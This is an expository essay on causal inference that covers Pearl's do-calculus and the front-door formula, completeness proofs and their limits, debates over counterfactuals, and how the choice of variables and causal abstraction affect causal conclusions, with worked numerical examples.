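Each of these graphs describes a single intervention, which explains the name. It does not specify how a patient's outcome with open surgery relates to the same patient's outcome with the keyhole operation. SCMs with independent background factors have the same implications for each intervention, but they also imply some independences between outcomes under different interventions. These extra independences are more controversial, because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

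### One formalism, two models

De Lara distinguishes equivalent formalisms from equivalent models. Two analysts can accept all the theorems, study the same data and still give the same symbol different meanings. In De Lara's example, they study how gender affects the score of a job application. Gender is 1 for men and 0 for women, and the data come from the equations

experience = α × gender + merit,
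score = experience + β × gender + other factors.

The analyst who uses the equations changes gender and lets experience respond, so she finds an effect of α + β. Her colleague uses potential outcomes and makes the usual assumption that they are independent of gender among applicants with the same experience, so he compares men and women with equal experience and finds an effect of β. If α is 2 and β is −2, she reports no effect and he reports that men lose two points.

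Consistency doesn't settle which of them is right, because it fixes only the potential outcome that actually happened. De Lara shows that without hidden confounding, the two approaches agree on average effects if the treatment does not influence the variables one adjusts for. Clinical trials normally satisfy this condition, because doctors record those variables before treatment. The equations in the example can also yield β if one sets both gender and experience, so the disagreement isn't really between two formalisms. But it shows that Rubin's Y(1) and Pearl's *do* are interchangeable only if the analysts mean the same intervention.

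### Whether there are facts about Alice

SCMs that agree on every experiment can still disagree about an individual, as the causal hierarchy theorem implies. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a drug trial in which the average health score is 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Individual scores differ from the average by an amount U, which is as likely to be positive as negative. Alice scored 5 at a dose of 4, so her U is −2.8. SCMs that agree on every experiment can disagree about what she would have scored at a dose of 6.

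In one model, each person's score is the average plus U, and the answer is 9.7 − 2.8 = 6.9. In another, the score is the average plus U at doses below 5 and the average minus U at doses above 5, and the answer is 9.7 + 2.8, or about 12.6. Because U is symmetric, both models predict the same results for every trial.

The statistician Philip Dawid called such questions metaphysical and argued in 2000 that causal inference does not need them. In his decision-theoretic approach, the aim is to choose an action. A doctor choosing a dose needs to know how scores are distributed at each dose, which she can learn from a trial, but not how a patient with a given score at one dose would have scored at another. Dawid thus accepts the first two rungs of Pearl's ladder and rejects the third. His criticism also applies to Rubin's approach, whose basic object is a pair of outcomes that nobody can observe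 together.

Pearl and others reply that people cannot do without counterfactuals. Whether a treatment harmed Alice depends on how she would have fared without it, and De Lara notes that common definitions of credit and fairness also use counterfactuals. To give counterfactuals a definite meaning, Pearl assumes that chance reflects our ignorance, so that we could predict a patient's outcome exactly if we knew enough about their physiology and history. In the simplest case, a *response variable* summarizes these details by assigning each patient to one of four types: those who recover only with the treatment, only without it, either way, or not at all. Each patient then has a definite counterfactual outcome, even if nobody can discover it.

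Dawid and Vanessa Didelez answered that such determinism is out of favour in science and is an odd foundation for a general theory of causation. Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that if a response variable stands for real features of the patient, Pearl is assuming that such features always exist, but if it is only a mathematical device, his counterfactuals describe the device and not the patient.

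### Beckers's compromise

Beckers argues that chance can appear in a model even if the world is deterministic. Suppose a machine has six states in its most detailed description, and a display shows the number of the current state. An engineer records only whether the machine is in state 6. If it is not, which of the other five numbers appears is a matter of chance given her record. She could try to remove the chance by adding a variable that selects the number. But one can set the variables of an SCM independently, so the new variable would also have to take different values when the machine is in state 6. Those values would stand for different ways of being in state 6, and by assumption there are none.

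One could object that she should have recorded the state itself. Beckers answers that nobody has given rules for choosing variables that would always avoid the problem. Many useful variables, such as inflation or civil war, have no agreed translation into microscopic terms.

Beckers therefore keeps both the chance and the counterfactuals. If the model includes every real cause of an outcome, any chance that remains operates independently under each treatment. Beckers cites an example by Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil, in which someone must choose between two revolvers, one with six chambers and one with seven, then spin the cylinder and fire at himself. Each gun holds one bullet. If he picks the six-chambered gun and survives, the probability that the other gun would have killed him is still 1/7, because the two outcomes are independent.

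In the earlier trial, half the patients in each group recover. For Pearl, this result is compatible with any number of the treated patients who recovered, from none to all, staying ill without treatment, whereas for Beckers exactly half of them would have stayed ill if no other cause affects recovery.

That condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example, the drug saves only people with a natural resistance, and it would have saved 2.2% of those who died without it. Beckers's rule gives the same figure if resistance is in the model. Someone who left resistance out and still treated the outcomes as independent would get 25%. Beckers expects the condition to hold mainly for systems that people have built, such as computer programs and factories.

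Beckers proves that this account gives the same results as one that Sainyam Galhotra and Halpern published in 2024, and notes that Dawid had suggested the independence assumption in 2000. The proposal answers Dawid's objection to determinism, but not his objection that nobody can test counterfactuals, since no experiment could test the independence assumption either. Beckers accepts that the assumption is an artificial device, meant to keep outcomes that never happened from affecting the result.

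### What the agreement proves

The theorems are good evidence that "the effect of an intervention" is a single concept. Wright began with guinea pigs and Neyman with crop yields, yet their successors arrived at models that match whenever composition and reversibility hold. The evidence is weaker than it is for computability, where the definitions agree without any such condition and the inventors worked more independently than Pearl, who knew the potential-outcomes literature when he developed his theory.

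Agreement between the two formalisms also can't support the assumptions they share. Both rely on the assumption that one can set a variable while leaving the rest of the system alone, so their agreement does not answer Cartwright's objection about the carburettor. Both also rely on the assumption that a patient has a definite outcome under a treatment she never received, which Dawid disputes.

The theorems also don't show which language is better to work in. Roman and Arabic numerals represent the same numbers, but long division is much easier with Arabic numerals. Pearl claims that graphs are conceptually clearer, and a graph does make it easy to see that one should not adjust for an infection that the operation caused. In passages that Ibeling and Icard quote, Stephen Morgan and Christopher Winship praise potential outcomes for making analysts consider from the start how effects differ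 between individuals, and Imbens praises them for their practical guidance. The complier method supports the case for potential outcomes, because one of its main assumptions is about individuals and cannot be drawn as a graph. But the method's notation also included an assumption that would have had to be derived in a structural model. Deciding between the languages would require comparing how often researchers make mistakes in each.

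## How much the do-calculus can derive

The adjustment formula gives the effect of a treatment when researchers have measured enough other variables, such as the size of a kidney stone. For the many cases where they have not, Pearl published three rules in 1995, called the do-calculus, for rewriting an expression that contains *do* until only ordinary probabilities are left. Once the causal graph is drawn, applying the rules takes no judgement about medicine or economics, so it is a mathematical question whether they can derive every effect that the graph and those probabilities determine.

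### Fisher's hidden gene

*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) uses as an example Ronald Fisher's suggestion that the same genes lead people to smoke and to get lung cancer. Fisher's opponents cited the lower cancer rates of light smokers and of people who had quit. Fisher replied in *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957) that any theory that explains the main association may be expected to explain these facts too.

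A year later, Fisher had some data. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) compared the smoking habits of German twins. The habits were distinctly different in 12 of 51 pairs of identical twins and in 16 of 31 pairs of fraternal twins, so he concluded that genes have a considerable influence on smoking. This supports an arrow from genes to smoking, but his hypothesis also requires an arrow from the same genes to lung cancer, and for that he offered only an expectation. The blog post *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) quotes Paul Stolley's 1991 complaint that Fisher never produced data or organized a study to follow up his hypothesis. Stolley overlooked the twin data, but his complaint is fair for the link between genes and cancer.

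Nobody in the 1950s could measure the supposed gene, so nobody could adjust for it. More records of who smoked and who fell ill would not have helped.

### Same data, different effects

*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines an effect as *identifiable* if any two models with the same graph and the same probabilities for the observed variables also give the same effect. The graph and the data then determine the effect, whatever the equations are. To prove that an effect is not identifiable, one finds two models with the same graph and observed probabilities but different effects.

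The simplest failure has an arrow from smoking to cancer and a hidden gene that influences both. Suppose that half the population carry the gene, and that 80% of carriers and 20% of other people smoke. Here are two invented models:

| | Only the gene causes cancer | Only smoking causes cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer | 20% for carriers, 5% for others | 17% for smokers, 8% for others |
| Cancer among smokers | 17% | 17% |
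| Cancer among non-smokers | 8% | 8% |
| Cancer if everyone smoked | 12.5% | 17% |
| Cancer if nobody smoked | 12.5% | 8% |

In the first model, 80% of smokers are carriers, so their cancer rate is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%. A survey of smoking and cancer would give the same results under both models, but smoking adds nine percentage points to the risk in one and nothing in the other. Both fit the graph, because an arrow allows an influence without requiring it. If we require every arrow to have an effect, we can average the two models' risks for each kind of person. This gives a third model with the same data, in which both arrows have an effect and smoking adds 4.5 points.

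Pearl calls this arrangement a bow pattern. Adding a randomized variable that influences the treatment does not solve the problem. In a trial where patients may disobey their assignment, the data give upper and lower bounds on the drug's effect, but determining its exact value generally requires extra assumptions, such as those of the complier method.

*What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to make the effect in the bow graph derivable by measuring something new. One is to measure the common causes and adjust for them. The other is to leave them hidden and measure what lies between the treatment and the outcome. For smoking, Pearl proposed measuring the tar in people's lungs.

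### The three rules

The rules apply to any disjoint sets of variables X, Y, Z and W, where X and W may be empty. The notation Y ⊥ Z | X, W means that X and W together d-separate Y from Z.

1. *Ignoring an observation.* P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X.
2. *Exchanging an action and an observation.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.
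3. *Ignoring an action.* P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in the graph without the arrows into X and the arrows into Z. But if, with the arrows into X gone, some member of Z is a direct or indirect cause of a variable in W, the arrows into that member stay.

Rule 1 applies ordinary d-separation to the system after someone has set X. In Rule 2, deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths between Z and Y. If X and W block all of these paths, any remaining association between Z and Y comes from Z's influence, so observing Z and setting it give the same probabilities for Y. In Rule 3, deleting the arrows into Z represents someone setting Z. If no open path then connects Z to Y, setting Z does not affect Y.

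The exception in Rule 3 matters when W includes an effect of Z. Suppose that rain wets the grass and wet grass wets people's shoes. Wetting the grass with a hose does not change the chance that it rained. But wet shoes are normally evidence of rain, and they are not when a hose has wet the grass, so P(rain | do(wet grass), wet shoes) differs from P(rain | wet shoes).

*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) uses an equivalent wording that needs no exception. It adds a switch to the graph, with an arrow into Z, to show whether someone has set Z or left it alone. One may ignore the action if Y is d-separated from the switch given X and W, and exchange the action for an observation if Y is d-separated from the switch given X, W and Z.

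### The front-door formula

Let s stand for smoking, t for tar and c for cancer. The graph is

S → T → C, with a hidden gene G that has arrows to S and C.

It contains two substantial assumptions: smoking causes cancer only through tar, and the gene affects tar only through smoking. The goal is to express P(c | do(s)) without *do*. The laws of probability give

P(c | do(s)) = Σₜ P(t | do(s)) P(c | do(s), t).

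For the first factor, delete the arrow out of smoking. The only path left between smoking and tar is S ← G → C ← T, which the collider at C blocks. By Rule 2,

P(t | do(s)) = P(t | s).

No rule removes the *do* from the other factor directly, so the next step adds a second one. Without the arrow into smoking and the arrow out of tar, nothing connects tar to cancer. Rule 2, used in reverse, gives

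P(c | do(s), t) = P(c | do(s), do(t)).

Without the arrows into smoking and into tar, smoking is connected to nothing at all. By Rule 3, smoking makes no further difference once someone has set the tar:

P(c | do(s), do(t)) = P(c | do(t)).

What remains is the effect of tar on cancer. Splitting the population by smoking, with s′ standing for each possible value, gives

P(c | do(t)) = Σ P(c | do(t), s′) P(s′ | do(t)), summed over s′.

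Without the arrow into tar, the collider at C again blocks the only path between tar and smoking, so Rule 3 gives

P(s′ | do(t)) = P(s′).

Without the arrow out of tar, the only path from tar to cancer is T ← S ← G → C, and conditioning on smoking blocks it. By Rule 2,

P(c | do(t), s′) = P(c | t, s′).

Putting the pieces together produces the *front-door formula*:

P(c | do(s)) = Σₜ P(t | s) [Σ P(c | t, s′) P(s′)], with the inner sum over s′.

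Every term on the right comes from records of smoking, tar and cancer. The gene does not appear, although it influences both smoking and cancer. The formula combines how much smoking raises the chance of tar with how much tar, after adjusting for smoking, raises the chance of cancer. The calculation depends on measuring tar, even though statisticians had long warned against using measurements that the treatment affects.

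Suppose two towns both match the earlier table: half the people smoke, and 17% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers get cancer. In both towns, 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have tar in their lungs.

| Rate of cancer | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers with tar | 18% | 17% |
| Smokers without tar | 8% | 17% |
| Non-smokers with tar | 17% | 8% |
| Non-smokers without tar | 7% | 8% |

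In the first town, giving everybody tar would produce a cancer rate of 17.5%, the average of 18% and 17%, and giving nobody tar would produce 7.5%. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.9 × 17.5% + 0.1 × 7.5% = 16.5%. If nobody smoked, it would be 8.5%. Smoking therefore accounts for eight of the nine points. In the second town, the rate would be 12.5% with or without tar, so smoking has no effect and Fisher was right. A survey that didn't measure tar would give the same results in both towns.

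### Proofs that the rules suffice

Pearl published the rules without knowing whether they could derive every identifiable effect. A researcher who failed to find a derivation could not be sure that there was none. In 2006, Huang and Valtorta proved in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* that if the graph and the full probabilities of the observed variables fix an effect, some sequence of the rules and ordinary probability steps derives it. They also noticed that Rule 1 is redundant, because whenever it applies, one can turn the observation into an action by Rule 2 and then delete the action by Rule 3.

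Ilya Shpitser and Pearl proved the same theorem independently that year. Their *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions*, also from 2006, extended the theorem to effects among people with known characteristics. A doctor needs to know such effects when she chooses each treatment based on earlier test results.

Both proofs rely on an algorithm that either finds a formula or establishes that there is none. Shpitser and Pearl's version, the *ID algorithm*, simplifies one by Jin Tian. Its main idea is to split the graph into groups of variables that hidden common causes hold together. Two variables belong to the same group if they share a hidden cause, or if a chain of such links connects them. Leaving aside some bookkeeping, the algorithm

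- drops every variable that has no influence on the outcome,
- removes the treatment and sorts the remaining variables into groups,
- writes the effect as a sum of products, with one factor for each group, and
- tries to extract each factor from the group that contained it before the treatment was removed.

Each factor is the probability of a group's values if someone set all the variables outside the group. In the smoking graph, tar and cancer form separate groups once smoking is removed, so the factors are P(t | do(s)) and P(c | do(t)). In the full graph, the gene puts smoking and cancer in the same group, whose factor is P(s′) P(c | s′, t). Smoking doesn't affect cancer once someone has set the tar, so the algorithm can sum this factor over s′ to get P(c | do(t)), which is the inner sum of the front-door formula.

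Without tar in the graph, the algorithm must again extract cancer from the group of smoking and cancer, but smoking now influences cancer directly. Summing over smoking would give the cancer rate under people's present habits, not the rate if everyone smoked. The algorithm has no other step to try, so it reports failure.

Shpitser and Pearl call the obstacle a *hedge*. It consists of two groups of variables, one inside the other, such that

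- hidden common causes hold each group together,
- the larger group contains a treatment variable and the smaller does not,
- within each group, arrows lead from every variable to the same final variables, and
- these final variables belong to the outcome or influence it by paths that avoid the treatment.

Hedges are the only obstacle to deriving an effect, and the bow pattern in Fisher's dispute is the smallest hedge. Its larger group is smoking and cancer, and its smaller group is cancer alone. Whenever there is a hedge, Shpitser and Pearl can build two models that produce the same data but give different effects. In both of their models for the bow, a fair coin decides who has the gene, and the people who have it are the ones who smoke. In the first model, people get cancer if they have the gene or smoke, but not both. In the second, nobody ever gets cancer. Since smoking always matches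 the gene, nobody gets cancer in the first model either. But if everyone had to smoke, half of the first population would get cancer and none of the second.

Shpitser and Pearl wrongly claimed that an effect is identifiable only if there is no hedge for any subset of its treatments and outcomes. In *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, Shpitser (2023) describes a counterexample that Ema Perković brought to his attention. In a graph with two treatments, the effect of setting both is identifiable, but the effect of setting only one of them is not, so a hedge for a subset does not always make the full effect unidentifiable. The correct condition is that there is no hedge for the effect in question. The mistake did not affect the algorithm, which still finds a formula whenever one exists. The algorithm is also fast, because no step can prevent a later one from succeeding, so it never has to go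 back and try another order.

When an effect is unidentifiable, researchers can still use the graph to decide what to measure next. Väänänen and colleagues proved that a new measurement along one arrow, or of the common causes behind one hidden link, makes the effect identifiable if and only if that arrow or link belongs to every hedge. They checked all 469 million unidentifiable cases in graphs of two to six variables. One such measurement was always enough with two variables, but with six it was enough in only 55% of cases.

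### Combining studies

The same rules can help decide whether a trial's result applies elsewhere, which Deaton and Cartwright consider the weak point of trials. Pearl imagines a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to use in New York, where people are older. If the trial reports the effect for each age z, and the cities differ only in age, the effect in New York is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), summed over z,

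where the asterisk marks New York's probabilities. Now suppose instead that z is skill in a language, which affects neither treatment nor outcome, and that the cities have the same ages but differ in how skill depends on age. The Los Angeles result then holds in New York without any reweighting. Both cases present the same difference in z, and only the graph shows which calculation is right. Elias Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the rules are sufficient for this problem too.

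### Where the rules fall short

Researchers had proved completeness separately for each kind of data, always using an algorithm for that kind. *On the Incompleteness of do-calculus for Universal Identifiability* (Kivva, Novik and Kiyavash, 2026) gives a general definition, under which the do-calculus is complete for a problem if its three rules and the standard steps of probability can derive every effect that the available data determine. The paper confirms the main earlier theorems under this definition, but proves that completeness fails when the data may be any collection of partial tables.

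Their example is the graph

W ← X ← U → Z → T,

in which U is hidden and T no longer stands for tar. Suppose that three surveys each asked about two variables, giving tables for X and Z, for X and T, and for Z and W. No survey asked the same people about W and T, and the problem is to find P(w, t).

The tables do fix it. Since X screens off W from the other variables and Z screens off T,

P(z, w) = Σ P(w | x) P(x, z), summed over x,
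P(x, t) = Σ P(t | z) P(x, z), summed over z,
P(w, t) = Σ P(w | x) P(x, t), summed over x.

The surveys do not contain P(w | x), and several versions of it may satisfy the first equation. To see that they all give the same answer, substitute the second equation into the third and then use the first:

P(w, t) = ΣΣ P(w | x) P(x, z) P(t | z) = Σ P(t | z) P(z, w), with the last sum over z.

The last expression does not contain P(w | x), so every version that fits the surveys gives the same P(w, t). One can therefore substitute any solution of the first equation into the third.

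Yet no single formula built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division gives this answer in every case. Kivva and colleagues show this with variables that take the values 1 and −1 equally often. Let r be the correlation between X and Z, p the correlation between X and T, and q the correlation between Z and W. If r is not zero, the correlation between W and T is

pq / r.

With r = 0.2 and p = q = 0.1, for example, pq/r is 0.05. If r is zero, p and q are also zero and the fraction becomes 0/0, but the true correlation is 0 because nothing then connects W with T. Rewriting the fraction does not help, because any fraction equal to pq/r has a denominator that is zero when all three correlations are zero. The three rules and the steps of probability produce only formulas of this kind, so they cannot derive P(w, t).

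Kivva and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limitation of the do-calculus, and it is one for anyone who wants a single system of rules for merging data sets. But neither the surveys nor the question in their example involves an intervention. The rules fail here because they have no way to solve a set of equations that may have many solutions, or to switch to a different procedure when r is zero, not because they lack a principle about causes. The example leaves open whether the rules fail on some other problem with partial tables for a causal reason.

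### A complete calculus and a wrong graph

For the standard problem, where the graph and the joint distribution of the observed variables are known, the 2006 theorems show that the rules can derive every causal effect that this information determines. The theorems don't establish whether the graph is true. Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Jarvisalo (2015) point out that data alone generally cannot determine the graph, and Pearl acknowledged in 1995 that observational studies usually cannot test its assumptions.

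Chen and Mooij's algorithm reduces the dependence on a single graph by starting from the whole class of graphs that a learning method could not tell apart. It also allows for samples that include only certain people, such as hospital patients. It returns a formula only if the formula is correct for every graph in the class. This helps researchers who do not know the graph, but they still have to accept the learning method's causal assumptions, such as faithfulness.

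The front-door result in the smoking example depends on the assumption that no arrow runs directly from smoking to cancer. The front-door graph fits any table of smoking, tar and cancer, so no such table could refute it. For the second town, the front-door formula implies that smoking is harmless. But the same table could arise if the gene had no influence on cancer and smoke damaged the lungs through a gas, while tar did nothing. Smokers would then have a 17% risk and non-smokers an 8% risk, with or without tar, so smoking would more than double the risk. A researcher who suspected the gas would add an arrow from smoking to cancer. That arrow restores the bow pattern, so the ID algorithm would classify the effect as not identifiable.

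## Whether the answer depends on the variables and the level of detail

A causal question can lack an answer even if every arrow in the graph is right, because the graph may contain the wrong variables. The standard example is total cholesterol. Blood carries cholesterol in two main forms: low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which helps to prevent it. Researchers once considered only the total. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) recounts that trials of diets that changed this total reached opposite conclusions about whether higher cholesterol increased or reduced heart disease.

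### One total, several effects

Suppose that a patient's risk score is

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL.

Setting total cholesterol to 200 has no single effect on the score. The score is 190 if the total is made up of 130 LDL and 70 HDL, but 250 if it is made up of 150 LDL and 50 HDL.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call such a manipulation ambiguous. In their invented population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other:

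| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Of these people, 48% have heart disease. Giving everybody a medium total cholesterol would lower the figure to 10% if it meant high HDL and low LDL, and raise it to 80% if it meant low HDL and high LDL. In a survey, 61% of people with a medium total would have heart disease, but that figure only reflects how common each combination is.

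A randomized trial would not reveal the problem. Two faultless trials of different drugs could give risks of 10% and 80% at the same medium total, because the problem is not confounding. Rubin's assumption that a treatment has no hidden versions excludes such cases, but neither trial's results would show that the assumption was false.

A coarse variable can also be good. In another of Spirtes and Scheines's examples, the risk of heart disease is 10% when total cholesterol is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high, whichever form of cholesterol makes up the total. Setting the total to medium then has one definite effect on heart disease. It has no definite effect on a disease that only HDL causes, so whether total cholesterol is a good variable depends on which effect one wants to know. The example also violates faithfulness, because the two ways of reaching a medium total carry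 exactly the same risk and nothing in the graph implies that they should. Spirtes and Scheines had to modify the faithfulness assumption to allow good coarse variables.

The wrong variable can also cause errors in algorithms that infer graphs from data. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) considers total cholesterol and two diseases, one caused by HDL and the other by LDL. The two forms of cholesterol are independent, so the diseases are too. Among people with the same total, however, the diseases are dependent, because someone with less HDL must have more LDL. The same pattern allowed a computer to infer that two coins affect a bell. Here it would lead to the conclusion that the diseases cause total cholesterol, which is backwards. The paper proposes to detect such variables by statistically separating the data into independent sources of variation.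 Total cholesterol then has no source of its own, since everything that changes it also changes one of the diseases.

### The same system in other variables

Total cholesterol throws information away, but changing the variables can alter a graph even if no information is lost. Let U and V be independent random quantities with a variance of 1, and let

A = U,
B = 0.1A + V.

The graph is A → B. Now describe the same system with two new variables:

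Y = B − 0.1A,
X = A + 0.1Y.

Anybody who knows X and Y can recover A and B, so the new description is complete. Substituting the original equations gives

Y = V,
X = 0.1Y + U,

and the graph is Y → X. X is nearly the same variable as A, and Y is nearly the same as B, with a correlation of 0.995 in each case, yet the arrow has reversed. Describing the system by A and Y removes the arrow altogether, because A = U, Y = V, and changing either leaves the other alone.

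These models agree about everything that happens. Suppose somebody raises V by 1. In the first model, B rises by 1 and A stays the same, so the change in B has not affected A. In the second, Y rises by 1 and X rises by 0.1, so the change in Y has affected X. The models differ only in which actions count as changing one variable at a time.

Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, shows that redefining variables can do worse than reverse an arrow. If B = 3A + V, replacing A and B with 2A + B and A + 2B turns a single arrow into a loop, in which each new variable depends on the other. He also considers two particles whose positions, P₁ and P₂, are independent. The variables C = 2P₁ + P₂ and D = P₁ + 2P₂ have a correlation of 0.8, although neither causes the other. They have no common cause either, because C and D redescribe the positions and are not caused by them. This breaks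 the rule, used by both Reichenbach and the Markov condition, that variables with no causal connection are independent.

Spirtes accepts that positions are the right variables for the particles. The particles are in different places, so changing C without changing D would require moving both particles at the same instant by coordinated amounts. But Spirtes doubts that this argument helps elsewhere. A country's output and its inflation are not in different places, and neither are a person's intelligence and personality. Real actions also don't always match the variables that researchers prefer. One drug might change LDL alone, while another might change total cholesterol without changing the difference between the two forms.

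In *Green and grue causal variables*, Eberhardt (2016) extends Spirtes's result to linear structural models in general and asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose among sets of variables. A → B and Y → X are equally simple, because each model has one arrow with a strength of 0.1. To choose between them, we need to know which actions are possible and what they leave undisturbed.

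### What to ask of a variable

The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argued in 2016 that causal questions need well-defined interventions. Reber (2026), in *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, paraphrases his example that asking whether obesity causes death is coherent only if we specify an intervention on obesity, including how it works and how long it takes. Each specification gives a different causal question.

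Interventions on weight can have different effects for two reasons. First, an intervention may affect the heart in other ways, as exercise may benefit it directly as well as through weight loss. Woodward's conditions already exclude interventions with such side effects. Second, a weight of 90 kg can consist of different proportions of muscle and fat, just as a total cholesterol of 200 can consist of different proportions of LDL and HDL. Even an intervention with no side effects has to produce a particular proportion, so the effect of weight itself is ambiguous.

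*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong, 2022) draws a similar distinction. Dong calls an intervention well defined if the effect of interest is definite under ideal interventions and researchers can identify that effect using the intervention they actually have. Dong would replace the question "Is X a cause?" with "Should we use X as a cause in this study?", since the same variable can suit one study and not another.

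Pearl (2018) argues in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* that causal relations exist whether or not anyone can manipulate the variables, and that a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. On this view, sex is a cause because hormone levels respond to it. This is a good reply to Holland's rule that attributes cannot be causes, but it does not meet Hernán's demand. Heart disease responds to cholesterol, but its response to a total cholesterol of 200 is still indefinite.

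Woodward has proposed more general criteria for choosing variables. Among other things, he recommends variables such that

- each can take any of its values whatever the values of the others,
- setting one to a given value has the same effect on the others, however one does it,
- the relationships among them stay stable when background conditions change,
- the graph needs few arrows, rather than linking everything to everything else, and
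- people can measure and manipulate them in practice.

A graph that contains LDL, HDL and their total fails the first criterion because LDL and HDL determine the total, and a graph with only the total and heart disease fails the second. Woodward agrees that such criteria depend on the goal of an inquiry, but he means broad goals, such as explaining rather than merely predicting. He thinks that once researchers choose a goal, the system they study determines which variables serve it.

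Reber is more sceptical, arguing that researchers have to define their variables before they can infer causes, and that no formalism can do this or check the result. Reber is mainly concerned with research on language models, where people claim, for example, that some component causes a model to be truthful. "Helpfulness" and "helpfulness that does not increase the company's liability" are different variables, and only a person can judge whether a measurement captures the intended one. Reber therefore recommends that researchers define each variable in ordinary language, check samples by hand, and publish the labelling procedure as well as the code.

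Reber is right that a person has to choose the variables and that there are too many alternatives to search, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. We are free to measure cholesterol in milligrams or millimoles, but total cholesterol isn't enough to predict a diet's effect on heart disease in either unit, because diets with the same total can have different effects. Reber's advice to check samples also assumes that people can get a variable wrong.

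### Intervening and then coarsening

Causal abstraction turns this factual part of the question into mathematics. It starts with a detailed model and a coarse one, and asks whether they agree about interventions. Rubenstein and colleagues use two maps to connect them. The map τ converts each detailed state into a coarse state, for example by adding LDL and HDL. The map ω converts each intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. The coarse model is an *exact transformation* of the detailed one if, for every permitted intervention i,

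τ applied to P(detailed state | do(i)) = P(coarse state | do(ω(i))).

Intervening in the detailed model and then coarsening the result (the left side) must give the same probabilities as coarsening the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarse model (the right side).

Total cholesterol fails this test. If we set LDL to 130 and HDL to 70 and then coarsen, the total is 200 and the risk is 190. If we set them to 150 and 50 and then coarsen, the total is still 200 but the risk is 250. If we coarsen first, both interventions become do(total = 200), and the coarse model predicts only one risk for it, which can't match both.

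Rubenstein and colleagues impose two further conditions on ω. Every coarse intervention must correspond to at least one detailed intervention, so that someone could carry it out. And if one detailed intervention extends another by setting further variables, the corresponding coarse interventions must be related in the same way. Without the second condition, doing nothing in the detailed model could count as an intervention in the coarse one. A researcher could also set one variable and then a second in the detailed model, while in the coarse model the second step would require undoing the first.

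The definition explains why some totals and averages work. Suppose that several causes W₁, …, Wₙ influence several effects Z₁, …, Zₘ, that all the influences are linear, and that permitted interventions set all the causes together, all the effects together, or both. If each unit of any cause adds the same amount a to the sum of the effects, then

total of the Z's = a × total of the W's + noise,

and it makes no difference how a given total is divided among the causes. For example, if a kilogram of fertilizer yields the same extra grain on any field, one can reason about total fertilizer and total grain without knowing which fields got it. In the risk formula, a unit of LDL adds 2 and a unit of HDL subtracts 1, so the total hides a difference that matters.

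The result also depends on which interventions are permitted. If everyone had an HDL of 50 and no treatment could change it, the total would be a good variable, with risk = 2 × total − 150. It would stop being one if someone discovered a drug that changes HDL.

### Loops from a process without loops

Coarsening can even change the kind of graph one needs. Imagine two neighbouring tables in a restaurant, where people at each table raise their voices to be heard over the other. If p and q are the noise levels of the tables on some scale, let

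pₜ₊₁ = 0.5qₜ + 3,
qₜ₊₁ = 0.5pₜ + 3.

Every arrow runs from one minute to the next, so the detailed graph has no loops. If both tables start silent, their levels go from 0 to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, and settle at 6. An observer who records only the settled levels can describe them by

p = 0.5q + 3,
q = 0.5p + 3,

in which p and q cause each other. The loop gives the right answers about interventions too. If the first table keeps its noise at 10 permanently, the second settles at 0.5 × 10 + 3 = 8, in the detailed model as well as the coarse one.

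Rubenstein and colleagues prove this for any linear process in which the background factors stay constant and disturbances die away. Requiring disturbances to die away excludes cases like Ann and Bob's party, whose equations have two solutions. The theorem covers only lasting interventions. A single shout from the first table would affect the second table for a few minutes but would not change the settled levels.

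This gives a clear meaning to models with loops, which can seem to require each variable to come before the other. It also means that whether a model has loops can depend on how often someone observes the system, and Pearl's graphs and the do-calculus usually rely on there being none.

### Stricter definitions

*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?*, an online explanation of Rubenstein and colleagues' work, points out that an exact transformation of a model need not be simpler than the original. Beckers and Halpern gave examples of this in 2019 and proposed a series of stricter definitions.

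One of Beckers and Halpern's changes is to let τ determine ω, which the modeller chooses in the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues. Under that earlier definition, if risk follows exactly from LDL and HDL, she could count the first diet as do(total = 200, risk = 190) and the second as do(total = 200, risk = 250), as if each diet had set the risk separately. If she permits no other interventions, the transformation is exact, but only because she has classified actions by their results, as Sofia did. When τ determines ω, both diets must count as do(total = 200), because they fix the total at 200 without fixing the risk, and the transformation correctly fails the test.

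They also require the agreement to hold for every distribution of the background factors. This excludes the model in which total cholesterol works only because everyone happens to have an HDL of 50. A further definition, strong abstraction, covers every possible intervention on the coarse model instead of a list the modeller selected.

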